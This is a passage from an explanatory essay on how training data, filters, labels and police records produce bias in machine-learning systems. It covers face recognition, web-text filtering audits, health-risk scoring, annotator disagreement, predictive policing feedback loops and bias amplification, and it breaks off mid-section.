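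The programs tested in *Gender Shades* guessed people's gender and did not identify them, so the figures don't directly measure how accurate police face searches are. The companies had not published their training data, so *Gender Shades* showed that the gap existed but could only suggest that skewed training data was the cause.

The obvious remedy is to collect more faces from the missing groups, although balancing a dataset doesn't always remove the difference in errors. Denton and colleagues object to how companies collect this data. Gathering more of it from people who are already heavily surveilled can impose on them further, even when the aim is to serve them better.

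In "An Other-Race Effect for Face Recognition Algorithms" (2011), Jonathon Phillips and colleagues compared algorithms from Western and East Asian countries, using entries from a 2006 US government evaluation. They merged eight Western algorithms into one system and five East Asian algorithms into another. At the strict settings most security uses need, where the system must almost never accept the wrong person, the Western system was more accurate on white faces and the East Asian system on East Asian faces. Across all settings, both did better on white faces, who were the majority in the database, but the gap was far larger for the Western system. People also recognise faces of their own race more easily.

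In a 2019 demographic report, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) repeated the comparison on a much larger scale, using 189 algorithms from 99 developers and about 18 million photographs. In one-to-one matching, where a program compares a face with a single claimed identity, a false positive means the program accepts the wrong person. Depending on the algorithm, false positives were 10 to more than 100 times as common in some groups as in others. Rates were generally highest for people from East and West Africa and East Asia, and lowest for people from Eastern Europe. But some algorithms developed in China had low false positive rates for East Asian faces.

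This exception is hard to explain if some faces are harder for any computer to tell apart. The most likely explanation is that developers train on the faces they can easily get, which tend to come from their own country. NIST suggested the same link but had no access to the training data, so the country of development is only a stand-in for what the data contained. Developers may also test and adjust their products on local faces, which would have a similar effect. The 2019 figures don't describe the products on sale now, and NIST still publishes error rates by sex, age and region of birth as companies submit new algorithms.

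### Recognising a dataset by its contents

In "Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias" (2011), Antonio Torralba and Alexei Efros ran the experiment that Liu and He later repeated. They trained a classifier to identify which of 12 datasets a picture came from, and it was right on 39% of new pictures, compared with about 8% for guessing. They also found that a car detector trained on one dataset usually did worse on the others, so the differences between datasets affected ordinary tasks as well.

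The network that Liu and He trained on three newer datasets was far better at identifying which dataset a picture came from. It might have only memorised pictures, so they split a single dataset at random into several false ones and repeated the experiment. A network can memorise which false dataset each training picture belongs to, but a random split leaves no pattern to learn, and the network did no better than chance on new pictures. Its success on the real datasets must therefore have come from something that the pictures in each one shared. Volunteers who tried the task got only about 45% right, where guessing would have given 33%.

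Researchers now use the test as a tool. *What Are We Really Measuring?* mentions a case in which they checked which driving datasets a network confused with each other, then added synthetic images to reduce the differences between the datasets.

The version for text is more revealing because it separates filtering from collection. In *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training*, Mansour and Heckel (2024) studied several open datasets for training language models. All of them came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and their makers had cleaned them in broadly similar ways. A classifier could still identify which dataset a single passage came from, and did so much better than people could. Small differences in the cleaning had changed the vocabulary, formatting and mix of subjects.

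Mansour and Heckel then generated text with language models trained on these datasets and gave it to the same classifier, which could often identify the dataset behind the model. Traces of a filter thus survive training and appear in the model's output. A traceable style isn't necessarily harmful, but it means that decisions about which pages to delete affect the text users see.

### How a web page gets through

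Most web pages don't end up in a training set. The details of selection vary between developers, but it typically has four steps. A blog post about cancer screening by a nurse in Lagos illustrates what can happen at each step.

1. A language detector estimates how likely it is that the page is in English, or whichever language the builders want. C4, a large text collection that Google made from Common Crawl, required a probability of 99%. Nigerian turns of phrase may lower the nurse's score.
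2. The page then meets a blocklist, which takes no account of context. The post may use an anatomical term that is on the list.
3. A quality classifier scores the rest. Builders train it to tell text they consider good from ordinary web pages, and they keep what scores above a threshold. OpenAI's filter for GPT-3 used Wikipedia, books and pages that Reddit users had linked to as its examples of good text. A personal post may not look much like any of these.
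4. Deduplication removes copies. If another site has reprinted the post, one version goes, and a news story that a thousand sites carry will count once.

Small differences in how much of each group's writing is filtered out add up over several steps. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each filtering step keeps 90% of one group's pages and 80% of another's, and that the steps are independent. After four steps, 66% (0.9⁴) of the first group's pages remain and 41% (0.8⁴) of the second's. If the second group wrote 10% of the original pages, it wrote about 6.5% of what is left.

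Builders filter captioned pictures in a similar way, except that the quality step usually checks whether the caption fits the picture. They often score the match with CLIP, an early vision-language model from OpenAI. *FineVision* (Wiedmann, Zohar and colleagues, 2025) describes the search for copies in such a collection. A program computes an embedding for each picture and flags two pictures as near-identical when the cosine similarity of their embeddings is at least 0.95. People then look at the overlapping collections before merging them.

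### Whose pages disappear

Language filters remove the most data. English made up about 35% of the raw collection that Wang and colleagues used, so keeping only English removes roughly two thirds of it. In *No Filter*, the model trained on the remaining English data mistook the Milad Tower in Tehran for the CN Tower in Toronto.

In *AboutMe* (2024), Li Lucy and colleagues ran ten language and quality filters on 10.3 million web pages where website owners describe themselves. They used the text to infer what the owners did and where they lived. The language detectors missed English from some parts of the world, and some quality classifiers in effect filtered by subject, favouring certain interests and occupations over others.

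The best-known audit of a blocklist concerns C4. The list came from Shutterstock, a company that sells stock photographs and had compiled it to keep rude words out of its search suggestions. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, asked which mentions of identity went together with removal. Their measure, pointwise mutual information, compares the removal rate for pages with a given word to the rate for all pages:

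PMI = log [ share of pages with the word that the list removes / share of all pages that it removes ]

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) measures whether the list removes pages containing a given word more often than pages in general. If it removes 10% of all pages but 30% of those that mention lesbians (invented figures), the ratio is 3 and the PMI is positive. A PMI of zero means that the word makes no difference. "Lesbian" and "gay" had some of the highest values. Many of the removed pages containing these words were not obscene, including discussions of same-sex marriage laws.

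Dodge and colleagues also found that the blocklist removed 42% of pages in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those in white American English. They inferred the dialect with a program that makes mistakes, but those mistakes alone are unlikely to explain such a large difference.

Quality classifiers depend on what their builders mean by quality. For *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022), Suchin Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt a filter like GPT-3's and ran it on American high-school newspapers. Newspapers from larger schools, and from richer, better educated and more urban areas, were more likely to pass. The filter's scores on other texts did not follow factual accuracy or literary prizes, so it was measuring something other than good writing, probably similarity to the sources it had learned from. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues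 (2026), in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, cite the study as an example of developers building their own values into a technical choice.

*Who's In and Who's Out?*, a 2024 paper by Rachel Hong and colleagues, examines the CLIP filter used on images in DataComp, a public competition in dataset design. The filter excluded data about LGBTQ+ people, older women and younger men at higher rates. CLIP was itself trained on web data, so its scores for new pictures depended on the captions in that data.

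The most recent audit, *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, June 2026), compares seven systems on the same sentences from Common Crawl, all of which mention people's gender or origin. Four are filters that developers use on training data, including the Shutterstock list. The other three are guardrails, which are models that check a chatbot's inputs and outputs for harmful content. These rates are from sentences that at least one of the four filters had flagged.

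| System | Cisgender people | Transgender people | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock list (filter) | 48.5% | 76.8% | 47.3% | 61.4% |
| Llama-Guard (guardrail) | 21.5% | 38.1% | 19.4% | 30.1% |
| MD-Judge (guardrail) | 33.0% | 48.1% | 31.3% | 43.3% |
| Qwen3Guard (guardrail) | 43.6% | 68.3% | 42.1% | 56.5% |

The table includes only sentences that had already set off some filter. Its first row therefore means that when a filter flags a sentence about transgender people, the reason is unusually often a word on a list of sexual terms. It doesn't mean that the list would delete three quarters of everything on the web about them. Another filter, a list of slurs, flagged sentences about transgender people less often than the rest (3.5% against 5.7%).

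Sentences that mention Central Americans were flagged at the most extreme rates. The Shutterstock list flagged 99.3% of them and Llama-Guard flagged 95.9%, compared with 26.2% for Llama-Guard on other regions. But two other filters, both trained classifiers, flagged only 8.1% and 0.4% of the same sentences. Stranisci and colleagues included any region with at least 50 sentences, so a rate this close to 100% may reflect a batch of similar pages, such as sexual advertising, more than how the filters handle mentions of Central Americans in general.

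Two linguistics students also read 500 of the sentences and decided whether to remove each one. They would have kept 88.5% of those the filters flagged and 91.3% of those the guardrails flagged. One flagged sentence they would have kept was a plain description of how doctors examine warts. The sample deliberately included many sentences on which the systems disagreed, so these percentages are probably higher than they would be for ordinary web text. Two readers also can't represent everyone the sentences concern. The filters also let through nearly 3,000 sentences in which MD-Judge found the kind of toxic or demeaning content that three of the four filters are meant to remove.

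### What filtering gains

Builders have good reason to filter raw web text. It is full of cut-off pages, menus, advertising and text generated by programs to attract search engines, and time spent training on these is largely wasted.

In *Repetition over Diversity*, Aynetdinov, Haller and Akbik (2026) measured the gain from filtering German training data. They started from 496 million web documents and built three filters, which selected for coherent text, text that contains facts, and text that explains things as a textbook would. They trained small language models on the results, each for 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), repeating the smaller collections several times to reach that total. They scored each model by its average over six tests.

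| Filter | Documents that pass | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None (random sample) | 100% | 34.35 |
| Coherence | 61% | 36.48 |
| Information value | 9% | 38.04 |
| Educational quality | 6% | 38.62 |
| All three together | 5% | 39.24 |

The strictest filter improved the score by 4.89 points. The gain was 5.14 points with a model about three times as large, so it didn't shrink as the model grew. Filtering also helped models that were later trained to follow instructions, raising the smaller model's share of correct answers from 9.1% to 14.4%.

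Four of the six tests cover school or university subjects, where a filter that favours textbooks would be expected to help. But scores also rose by about four points on each of the other two, in which a model continues everyday stories, so the gain in ability seems real. Aynetdinov and colleagues did not test their models for bias, and they point out that educational texts can carry prejudices too and that repeating the texts several times might strengthen those prejudices.

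Their table suggests that builders could get only part of the gain without excluding people. The coherence filter, which removes only broken text and keeps 61% of the documents, accounts for 2.13 of the 4.89 points, a little under half. To get the rest, builders have to discard most of the coherent documents too, and they can exclude people at this step by favoring one kind of writing. A strict filter doesn't always help, either. One that another team had made for German kept 14% of the documents and produced a model that scored 33.14, worse than using no filter.

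Wang and colleagues compared image datasets of the same size with and without the CLIP filter. The filter improved results on standard tests, which mostly use Western pictures, but worsened them on tests of cultural diversity. Pouget and colleagues found the same tradeoff with the English-only rule. They tried to avoid it by translating captions in other languages into English and by varying how much of the training used each set of data.

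| Training data | ImageNet test | Landmarks worldwide |
|---|---|---|
| English captions only | 70.4% | 43.8% |
| All languages, translated | 68.2% | 49.5% |
| All languages, then English for the last sixth | 70.3% | 45.9% |
| Equal mix from the start | 69.7% | 48.3% |

Finishing training on English captions restores nearly all of the ImageNet score but keeps only about a third of the gain on landmarks. The equal mix loses 0.7 points on ImageNet and keeps about four fifths of the gain. A developer who looks only at ImageNet, as many did, would choose the English captions and miss the loss on landmarks.

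A filter meant to select for quality can discard useful pictures because it handles non-English captions poorly. *Multilingual Diversity Improves Vision-Language Representations* (2024) compares keeping the best-scoring 30% of picture-caption pairs with the original captions and after translating all of them into English. Translating first raised accuracy on GeoDE, a set of everyday objects from six world regions, by 4.2 points on average and by 5.5 points for Africa. Accuracy rose for every region, including Europe.

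The need for strict filtering also depends on the material. Wiedmann and colleagues scored every question and answer in their collection for quality, and found that models did best when trained on examples with a broad range of scores instead of only the top ones. But their collection came from more than 200 datasets that other researchers had already put together, not from the raw web.

Some exclusions come from crude tools, and builders can reduce them with little effort by translating text before scoring it or by replacing a word list with a filter that considers context. Others follow from what the builders want. A filter that selects for textbook prose will drop most of what people write about their own lives, and a more accurate version would drop it more reliably.

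## Choosing the answer the model learns: labels, stand-in measures and arrest records

A supervised model needs an answer for each training example. Sometimes builders can look the answer up, such as whether a borrower repaid a bank loan. But they often want to predict something that nobody records directly, such as how ill a patient is or whether a comment is cruel, so they have to choose a record that approximates it.

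### Health spending in place of illness

American hospitals run programmes that give patients with complicated illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. The programmes are expensive, so hospitals use software to choose who gets a place. The industry estimates that such software scores about 200 million people a year. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined one of the most widely used products, using the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large hospital. Patients who scored above the 97th percentile qualified automatically, and the hospital asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

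The software used a year of insurance claims, with race left out, to predict what each patient would cost in the next year. Its predictions were about equally accurate for Black and white patients, so checking them against the software's own labels would have revealed few problems. Among patients with scores in the top 5%, Black patients went on to cost an average of $35,541 and white patients $34,059.

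Obermeyer and colleagues also had the patients' diagnoses and test results. At the 97th percentile of risk score, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes and higher blood pressure than white patients with the same score. These gaps arose because Black patients generated $1,801 less spending a year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Everyone in the study had insurance, but poorer patients can find it harder to get to a clinic or take time off work. There is also evidence that many Black patients trust the health system less and that doctors perceive them differently. The software predicted the lower spending correctly, and the hospital treated the prediction as a sign of better health.

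Black patients in the sample cost more on average than white patients ($8,442 a year against $7,540) because they were sicker. The shortfall in spending on Black patients appears only when one compares people in similar health, which requires measuring health separately from cost.

To estimate how many patients lost out, the researchers swapped healthier white patients just above the cut-off for sicker Black patients below it, until the two groups were equally ill at that point. This raised the share of Black patients among those who qualified automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%.

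The researchers then trained three new models on the same inputs, changing only the label. The table describes the 3% of patients each model scored highest.

| Label | Their share of all costs | Their share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
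| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the label from total costs to chronic conditions nearly doubled the share of Black patients among those selected for the programme. The selected patients also accounted for less of the spending, which matters to a hospital that runs the programme mainly to save money. Total cost was a defensible label, and most of the industry used it. But these programmes work largely by preventing emergencies, so avoidable costs would have fitted their purpose at least as well.

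The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own data from about 3.7 million patients and confirmed the problem. At the same scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. With a new label that combined health and cost, the excess fell 84%, to 7,758. This test used past records, so it doesn't show what happened to patients afterwards. The count of conditions is also a stand-in for health, because a patient who seldom sees a doctor may have undiagnosed illnesses. Black patients had fewer outpatient visits, so the count may understate how ill they were.

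Doctors had the final say on many places, but their decisions only slightly raised the share of Black patients among those enrolled, to 19.2%. Picking at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and picking those with the worst predicted health at each score would have given 26.9%.

### Asking people for the answer

For many tasks no record of the answer exists, so builders pay people to supply the labels. To train a filter for abusive comments, for example, they show workers thousands of posts and ask whether each one is toxic.

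The answers depend partly on who is asked. In "Annotators with Attitudes" (2022), Maarten Sap and colleagues had people of varied backgrounds and politics rate the same kinds of posts. Raters who were more conservative, or who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs, were less likely to call anti-Black posts toxic and more likely to call posts in African American English toxic. Even careful raters can disagree in this way. In an earlier study, Sap and colleagues found that raters called fewer posts in African American English offensive when they knew the dialect, so some of the disagreement comes from what raters know.

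Builders commonly settle disagreements among raters by majority vote, which can magnify the leanings of the people they recruited. Suppose 30% of the available raters would call a certain phrase toxic, and five of them vote. A majority will label it toxic about 16% of the time. If the builders recruit from a different pool, where 60% would call it toxic, that rises to about 68%. Doubling the share of raters who object roughly quadruples the chance of a toxic label. Training a model on only the winning label also discards the difference between a 3–2 vote and a unanimous one.

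"NLPositionality" (2023), by Sebastin Santy and colleagues, compared existing labels with the judgements of 1,096 volunteers from 87 countries, using 600 examples from datasets on hate speech and on socially acceptable behaviour. The original labels agreed best with Western, white, college-educated and younger people, and least with non-binary people and people whose first language wasn't English. The volunteers found the study online and chose to take part, so they don't represent their countries, but the comparison shows which kinds of people would most often disagree with the labels.

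The same group of people can give different labels if the question changes. In "Judging Facts, Judging Norms" (2023), Aparna Balagopalan and colleagues showed people photographs of dogs. Some said only whether certain features were present, such as whether the dog looked aggressive. Others read a housing rule against aggressive dogs and said whether each dog broke it. An aggressive dog breaks the rule by definition, but people who only described the dogs reported features that amounted to a violation more often than people who judged violations directly. The average difference was about 20% for the dogs and 8% for photographs of clothing that people compared with a dress code.

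Models trained on the descriptions were therefore harsher than models trained on the judgements. Perhaps people become more lenient when they know that a "yes" means somebody has broken a rule. A company that already has descriptive labels will be tempted to reuse them to enforce its rules, because collecting new labels costs money. If it does, its model will find violations that the labellers might have excused.

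Chatbots learn from a looser kind of label, a rater's choice of the better of two replies to the same prompt. Developers use many such choices to train a reward model, which then scores new replies in the raters' place. For InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who agreed with one another on roughly 73% of pairs. A reward model of the usual kind gives each reply one score, so it can't represent differences in taste. If 60% of raters prefer a blunt reply and 40% a gentle one, the blunt reply scores higher, and training a chatbot to get high scores pushes it toward being blunt with everyone.

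Hiring more varied raters solves only part of this, because raters can choose only between the replies they see. In "Cultivating Pluralism in Algorithmic Monoculture" (2025), Lily Hong Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and found that their preferences varied much more than the replies of 21 language models. If both replies express much the same values, a rater with different values can't record them. Zhang and colleagues got better results when they deliberately made the replies differ from each other.

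Ziems and colleagues point out that the client or project manager often decides which values the labels should reflect, and the annotators carry out that decision. When a model does the rating, the people who write its instructions have the same power.

### From an offence to an arrest

Unlike the people who produce the labels above, police officers record arrests as part of enforcing the law, and builders later reuse those records as a measure of crime.

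Police can make an arrest for an offence only if somebody reports it or an officer comes across it. *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems* (Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2021) gives reporting rates from a 2018 American survey of crime victims. Victims or others reported 63% of robberies, 61% of aggravated assaults, 38% of simple assaults and 25% of rapes and sexual assaults. Some victims don't report because they fear retaliation or know the offender, and others because they expect the police to think the matter trivial. Police have also discouraged victims from filing complaints in order to keep serious crime figures down. Once they know of an offence, officers still decide how to classify it and whether to arrest anyone.

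Write *r* for the chance that someone reports an offence, *d* for the chance that a patrol discovers it, and *a* for the chance of an arrest once the police know. If reporting and discovery are independent, then

expected arrests = offences × [1 − (1 − *r*)(1 − *d*)] × *a*

Two hypothetical districts each have 1,000 offences, and people report 40% of them. In the first district, patrols are rare and discover 5% of the unreported offences, so the police learn of 430 in total. In the second, patrols are frequent and discover 25%, so the police learn of 550. If officers make an arrest in 20% of known cases in the first district and 30% in the second, the totals are 86 and 165 arrests. A model that uses arrests as its label for crime will treat the second district as having nearly twice as much crime as the first.

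The records omit offences that nobody reported or discovered, so they can't show how many are missing. *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) describes a way to find areas whose records look unusual compared with those of similar areas, but cautions that an unusual pattern is not an estimate of missing crime.

The same difficulty affects the tools that courts use to predict reoffending. Neil and Zanger-Tishler (2024), in *Algorithmic Bias in Criminal Risk Assessment*, found that most research on racial bias in these tools treats arrest as an unbiased measure of offending. Researchers have long had reasons to doubt that, but hardly anyone has measured how much bias the use of arrest data adds to the scores. This also matters for the dispute over COMPAS, because a person who reoffended without coming to the attention of the police would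 be counted as not having reoffended.

### Drug crime in Oakland

In *To predict and serve?* (2016), Kristian Lum and William Isaac compared drug arrests in Oakland, California, with estimates of drug use there. They chose drug crime because a national health survey asks people about their drug use, and people have less reason to hide it from health researchers than from the police. They combined the survey with a simulated population that matched the city's residents to estimate how many drug users lived in each area. Estimated drug use was fairly even across the city, but two largely non-white, low-income areas had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the areas outside them.

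Lum and Isaac then gave the police records to an algorithm published by PredPol, a company that sold crime predictions to police departments. It resembles a model of earthquakes and aftershocks. Every area has a steady background rate of crime, and each recorded crime raises the expected rate there for a while:

expected rate = background rate + sum over past crimes of *θω*e^(−*ωt*)

Here *t* is the time since a past crime, *θ* is how many further crimes each one tends to set off, and *ω* is how quickly the effect fades. The formula doesn't include race or income. But the areas the algorithm flagged for extra patrols in 2011 were those where the police had already recorded the most drug crime. Black residents would have been targeted by police at about twice the rate of white residents, although the two groups used drugs at roughly equal rates.

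In a second simulation, Lum and Isaac assumed that officers would find 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and added those crimes to the records. The algorithm then predicted with steadily increasing confidence that crime was concentrated in the areas it had already picked. The simulation shows that the algorithm doesn't correct for the extra policing, but not that officers would find 20% more crime, since Lum and Isaac assumed that figure.

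No police force had received these predictions, as The Markup (2021) notes. PredPol told Mic that it left out drug crime because police can enforce drug laws selectively, which is close to conceding Lum and Isaac's point about drug records. Critics also objected that people don't always use drugs at home. In HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, Lum replied that about 65% of the recorded incidents were for possession, not dealing, and that most drug use happens indoors. She added that the records included incidents without an arrest, and that any other police data would have its own gaps.

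### Patrols that create their own evidence

Lum and Isaac's second simulation shows a feedback loop, in which a model's output changes the data that later trains it. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues worked out the mathematics of such loops in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2017), using a model simple enough to follow by hand.

One officer covers two districts, A and B. An urn holds one ball for each crime on record, red for A and black for B. Every morning someone draws a ball and puts it back, and the officer spends the day in the district that matches its colour. If the officer finds a crime there, another ball of that colour goes into the urn. Crimes in the other district add no balls, because no officer was there to see them.

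If the two districts have the same crime rate, the urn should settle at half red and half black. Instead, it settles at a proportion that depends on the balls it started with and on luck in the early draws. If it starts with one ball of each colour, every final proportion is equally likely, so the officer can patrol for years without learning that the districts' crime rates are the same.

If the rates differ even slightly, the model eventually sends every patrol to one district. Ensign and colleagues give the example of an officer who finds crime on 10% of days in A and 11% of days in B. Write *x* for B's share of the balls. The chance that the next new ball belongs to B is

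11*x* / [11*x* + 10(1 − *x*)]

B's share of the new balls is always more than *x*, its current share, unless one colour has already disappeared. B gets 52.4% of the new balls when it has 50% of the existing ones, and 62.3% when it has 60%. Its overall share therefore tends to rise, which brings it more patrols.

This result concerns the very long run. With rates this close, B's count grows roughly as A's count to the power 1.1. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour and we ignore chance, A would need about 3.5 billion recorded crimes before B had 90% of the balls, which is more than any police force would ever record.

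The process speeds up when old records drop out, as they do in PredPol's system, which uses only records from a limited period. Ensign and colleagues simulated this with Lum and Isaac's figures for two Oakland areas, giving each record a 1% chance of being removed per round. Based on estimated drug use, 56.7% of patrols should have gone to the first area. Over 1,000 simulated days, the model moved towards sending all of them there.

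Real systems also use crimes that residents report, which enter the records no matter where officers are. If reported and discovered crimes count equally and both reflect the true rates, the paper's formula gives the first area about 60% of patrols with the same Oakland figures, close to the correct 56.7%. Ensign and colleagues stress that the error doesn't disappear. But it is much smaller than when the records contain only crimes that officers discover, so the severity of a feedback loop depends heavily on where the records come from.

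They also propose a correction. If 90% of patrols go to A, officers will discover nine times as many crimes there as in B even when the crime rates are equal. So the police should discard 90% of the crimes discovered in A and 10% of those discovered in B before updating the model. The two districts then contribute equally:

A: 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09  B: 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09

Survey researchers do something similar when they give less weight to people they were more likely to contact. The correction changes only the input data, so a police force could apply it to a commercial product without seeing the code. In simulations with PredPol's algorithm, the corrected predictions were still noisy but fluctuated around the correct proportions. The correction relies on officers discovering crime at its true rate wherever they go, so it may fail if they look harder or arrest more readily in one district.

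### Tests with real patrols and victims' reports

The urn model also leaves out deterrence. If patrols prevent crimes, a heavily patrolled district may end up with fewer records. Akpinar and colleagues describe a trial in Pittsburgh that reported a 34% drop in serious violent crime in temporary hot spots. Officers made only four arrests in 20,000 patrols of those hot spots, far too few to drive a feedback loop through arrests. By contrast, a trial in Shreveport, Louisiana, found no statistical evidence that its predictions reduced crime.

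The most direct test for racial bias comes from a trial in three Los Angeles police divisions in 2011–2013, which Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018) analysed in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* Each day, officers received a map with 20 boxes to patrol, each 500 feet square. An algorithm chose the boxes on randomly selected days and a police analyst chose them on the others, and the officers didn't know which method was used. The algorithm used reports of burglary, car theft and theft from cars.

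The racial and ethnic make-up of the people arrested did not differ significantly between the two kinds of day (p = 0.70; the usual threshold is below 0.05). Total arrests in the divisions stayed about the same or fell slightly, but arrests inside the boxes roughly doubled on the algorithm's days. Brantingham and colleagues attribute this to the algorithm choosing places with more crime, since arrests per crime were no higher than in the analysts' boxes.

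The trial is good evidence that switching from analysts to this algorithm didn't produce a large, immediate change in who was arrested. It can't show that the arrests were fair, as Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge, because the analysts' maps may have had the same bias. The trial also didn't measure stops and searches that ended without an arrest. It found no significant difference, but there may still have been one it didn't detect. Because it switched methods from day to day, it also couldn't show what years of feedback would do. The Markup describes the study as the work of PredPol's founders.

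*Algorithmic Policing* (Jabri, 2023) instead examined what happens in a box when police patrol it. In November 2019, an American jurisdiction with more than a million people added two types of burglary to the crimes that PredPol used, which changed the boxes that officers saw. The software kept generating the old boxes too, so Jabri could compare patrolled boxes with similar ones that officers no longer received. Patrols reduced serious crime by about three incidents per 1,000 boxes, with no sign that it moved to neighboring areas. But racial gaps in arrests grew. Arrests of white people for serious violent crime fell significantly, and there was weaker evidence that arrests of Black people for traffic incidents rose.

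Jabri's results are compatible with those from Los Angeles, where both maps sent officers to boxes and only the method of choosing the boxes differed. They also suggest that a feedback loop can run in either direction. Patrols that deter burglary leave fewer burglaries on record, which should lead the model to send fewer patrols. If a model used traffic offences, patrols that uncovered more of them would lead it to send more patrols. Leaving out offences that officers mostly discover themselves, as PredPol says it does with drug crime, therefore reduces one source of runaway feedback.

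Victims' reports are still biased if people in some places report less. Suppose one district has 100 burglaries and residents report 10% of them, while another has 60 and residents report 30%. The police know of 10 in the first and 18 in the second, so a model trained on these reports would direct patrols to the safer district. Akpinar and colleagues studied this with a simulation of Bogotá, Colombia, using a survey of about 10,000 people that records how often people in each of 19 districts are victims of crime and how often they tell the police. They generated artificial crimes at the surveyed rates and deleted the ones that victims wouldn't have reported. Predicted hot spots moved away from districts with high crime and low reporting, towards districts where people reported more.

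Here the harm includes too little policing as well as too much, and it may not fall on the groups one might expect. In one American study that Akpinar and colleagues cite, 44% of assaults in which both the victim and the offender were Black were reported, against 25–33% for other combinations. They also explain that a city can't easily correct for these differences because surveys of victims rarely give results for single neighbourhoods. The American survey publishes reporting rates only for the country as a whole and for urban, suburban and rural areas.

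Police chose patrol areas from crime records long before they had machine learning, so predictive policing needs to be compared with those older methods. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) compares PredPol's method with two versions of traditional hot-spot mapping, using crime records from Baltimore. The simulations covered 300 days in eight scenarios, which varied the number of officers, the types of crime and whether residents reported crimes. All the methods developed feedback loops. PredPol's detected the most crime in seven of the eight scenarios and had the smallest racial gap in the allocation of officers in five. Semsar and colleagues warn that the bias of PredPol's method also grew faster, so it might do worse over a longer period.

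In some runs of the Baltimore simulation, the extra officers went to white neighbourhoods, the opposite of the result in Oakland. The simulation treated Baltimore's police records as the true pattern of crime, so it couldn't detect any bias already in them. But it suggests that a finding about one city's records may not hold for another's.

### Scoring people in Avon and Somerset

Some police forces also score individuals. In south-west England, Avon and Somerset Police built at least 23 models to predict, among other things, who would commit burglary, go missing or suffer domestic abuse. Wilding and Burgess reconstructed the programme from hundreds of pages of public records for their Liberty Investigates and WIRED investigation, *Police built a sprawling crime-prediction machine. Some results couldn't be trusted*.

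One of the models was meant to identify children at risk of sexual exploitation. The police and Bristol City Council had combined their records on nearly half a million people, and a charity supplied anonymised data on 1,000 children known to have suffered sexual abuse. The model searched for children who resembled them. Its label was therefore "known to the authorities as a victim", which leaves out every child whose abuse nobody had noticed. The former head of the project said that most of the children with the highest scores already had social workers. Researchers at Cardiff University warned in 2018 that the inputs could stand in for poverty.

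The police later wanted scores for the whole force area, which covers five councils, but they couldn't agree data-sharing terms with the other councils. They rebuilt the model using only police records, which show who has been a victim or a suspect but not who has been missing school. Council staff soon noticed that children they were worried about no longer appeared. One wrote that recent victims of sexual offences were scoring below people who had committed burglaries. By June 2023 the council had stopped using this model and a similar one for criminal exploitation. Independent reviewers wanted to test the models but couldn't, because nobody could find the code or the list of inputs.

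The police also gave WIRED more than 36,000 performance scores for 13 models dating from 2017 to 2024, and WIRED passed them to Eticas, a company that audits AI systems. Eticas concluded that most of the models had low precision, meaning that they were wrong about a large share of the people they flagged. The precision of a model that predicted burglars stayed below 10% for more than three years.

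Low precision is partly due to low base rates. If one person in 200 on the database commits a burglary, flagging people at random would be right 0.5% of the time, and a precision of 10% would be 20 times better. That might be good enough for deciding where to offer help, but it would be a poor reason to send officers to someone's door, since nine out of ten people flagged would not commit a burglary.

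The force says it never deployed the burglary model. When asked why it had years of performance data for the model, a spokesperson said an automated audit had kept scoring an old file that nobody had deleted. If so, the low precision harmed no one, and the scores are weak evidence of how the model would have performed on fresh data. The force also says it updates models or turns them off when it finds problems.

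The force does use the Offender Management App, which was designed to hold data on about 300,000 people. According to the force's latest figures, the app's model identifies one in three of the people who go on to offend, and one in four of those it flags do not offend. These figures presumably have the same gap as the training data, because the police can count only the offences they know about. If the model flags someone who commits a burglary and is not caught, the audit records a false positive. If police watch the people it flags more closely, they will detect more of their offences, and the model's precision will appear to improve.

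As evidence that it checks for bias, the force supplied a screenshot of an app that compares the average risk scores of white people and people of colour. The comparison had shown no significant difference. Eticas objected that this doesn't test whether the models treat people differently. Two groups can have the same average score while one of them has far more false positives. Comparing averages also can't show whether officers recorded the two groups' offences equally often. The force told WIRED that it is now looking for an independent party to review its models.

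## How training turns data into behaviour, and what else causes bias

A model can be more skewed than its training data, even when the labels are accurate, because training favours the answer that is right most often. When a picture or sentence is ambiguous, that is usually the most common answer in the data.

Suppose 67% of the cooking pictures in a collection show women, and some pictures are too dark or too closely cropped to show who is cooking. If the model has to name the cook's gender anyway, it can get about 67% of the unclear pictures right by always answering "woman". Answering "woman" for a random 67% of them would match the data better but would be right less often:

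0.67 × 0.67 + 0.33 × 0.33 = 0.56, or 56%

A model trained for accuracy will therefore call every unclear cook a woman. If *u* is the share of pictures that are unclear, and the model gets the clear ones right, the share of cooks it calls women is

0.67 × (1 − *u*) + *u*

If half the pictures are unclear, that comes to 83.5%. A model that reported a 67% chance of a woman for each unclear picture would not exaggerate, because the exaggeration comes from requiring a single answer for each one.

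### From 67% to 84%

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Men Also Like Shopping*, measured this effect, called bias amplification, on about 60,000 photographs of people doing 212 activities. For each activity, they calculated

*b* = pictures with women / (pictures with women + pictures with men)

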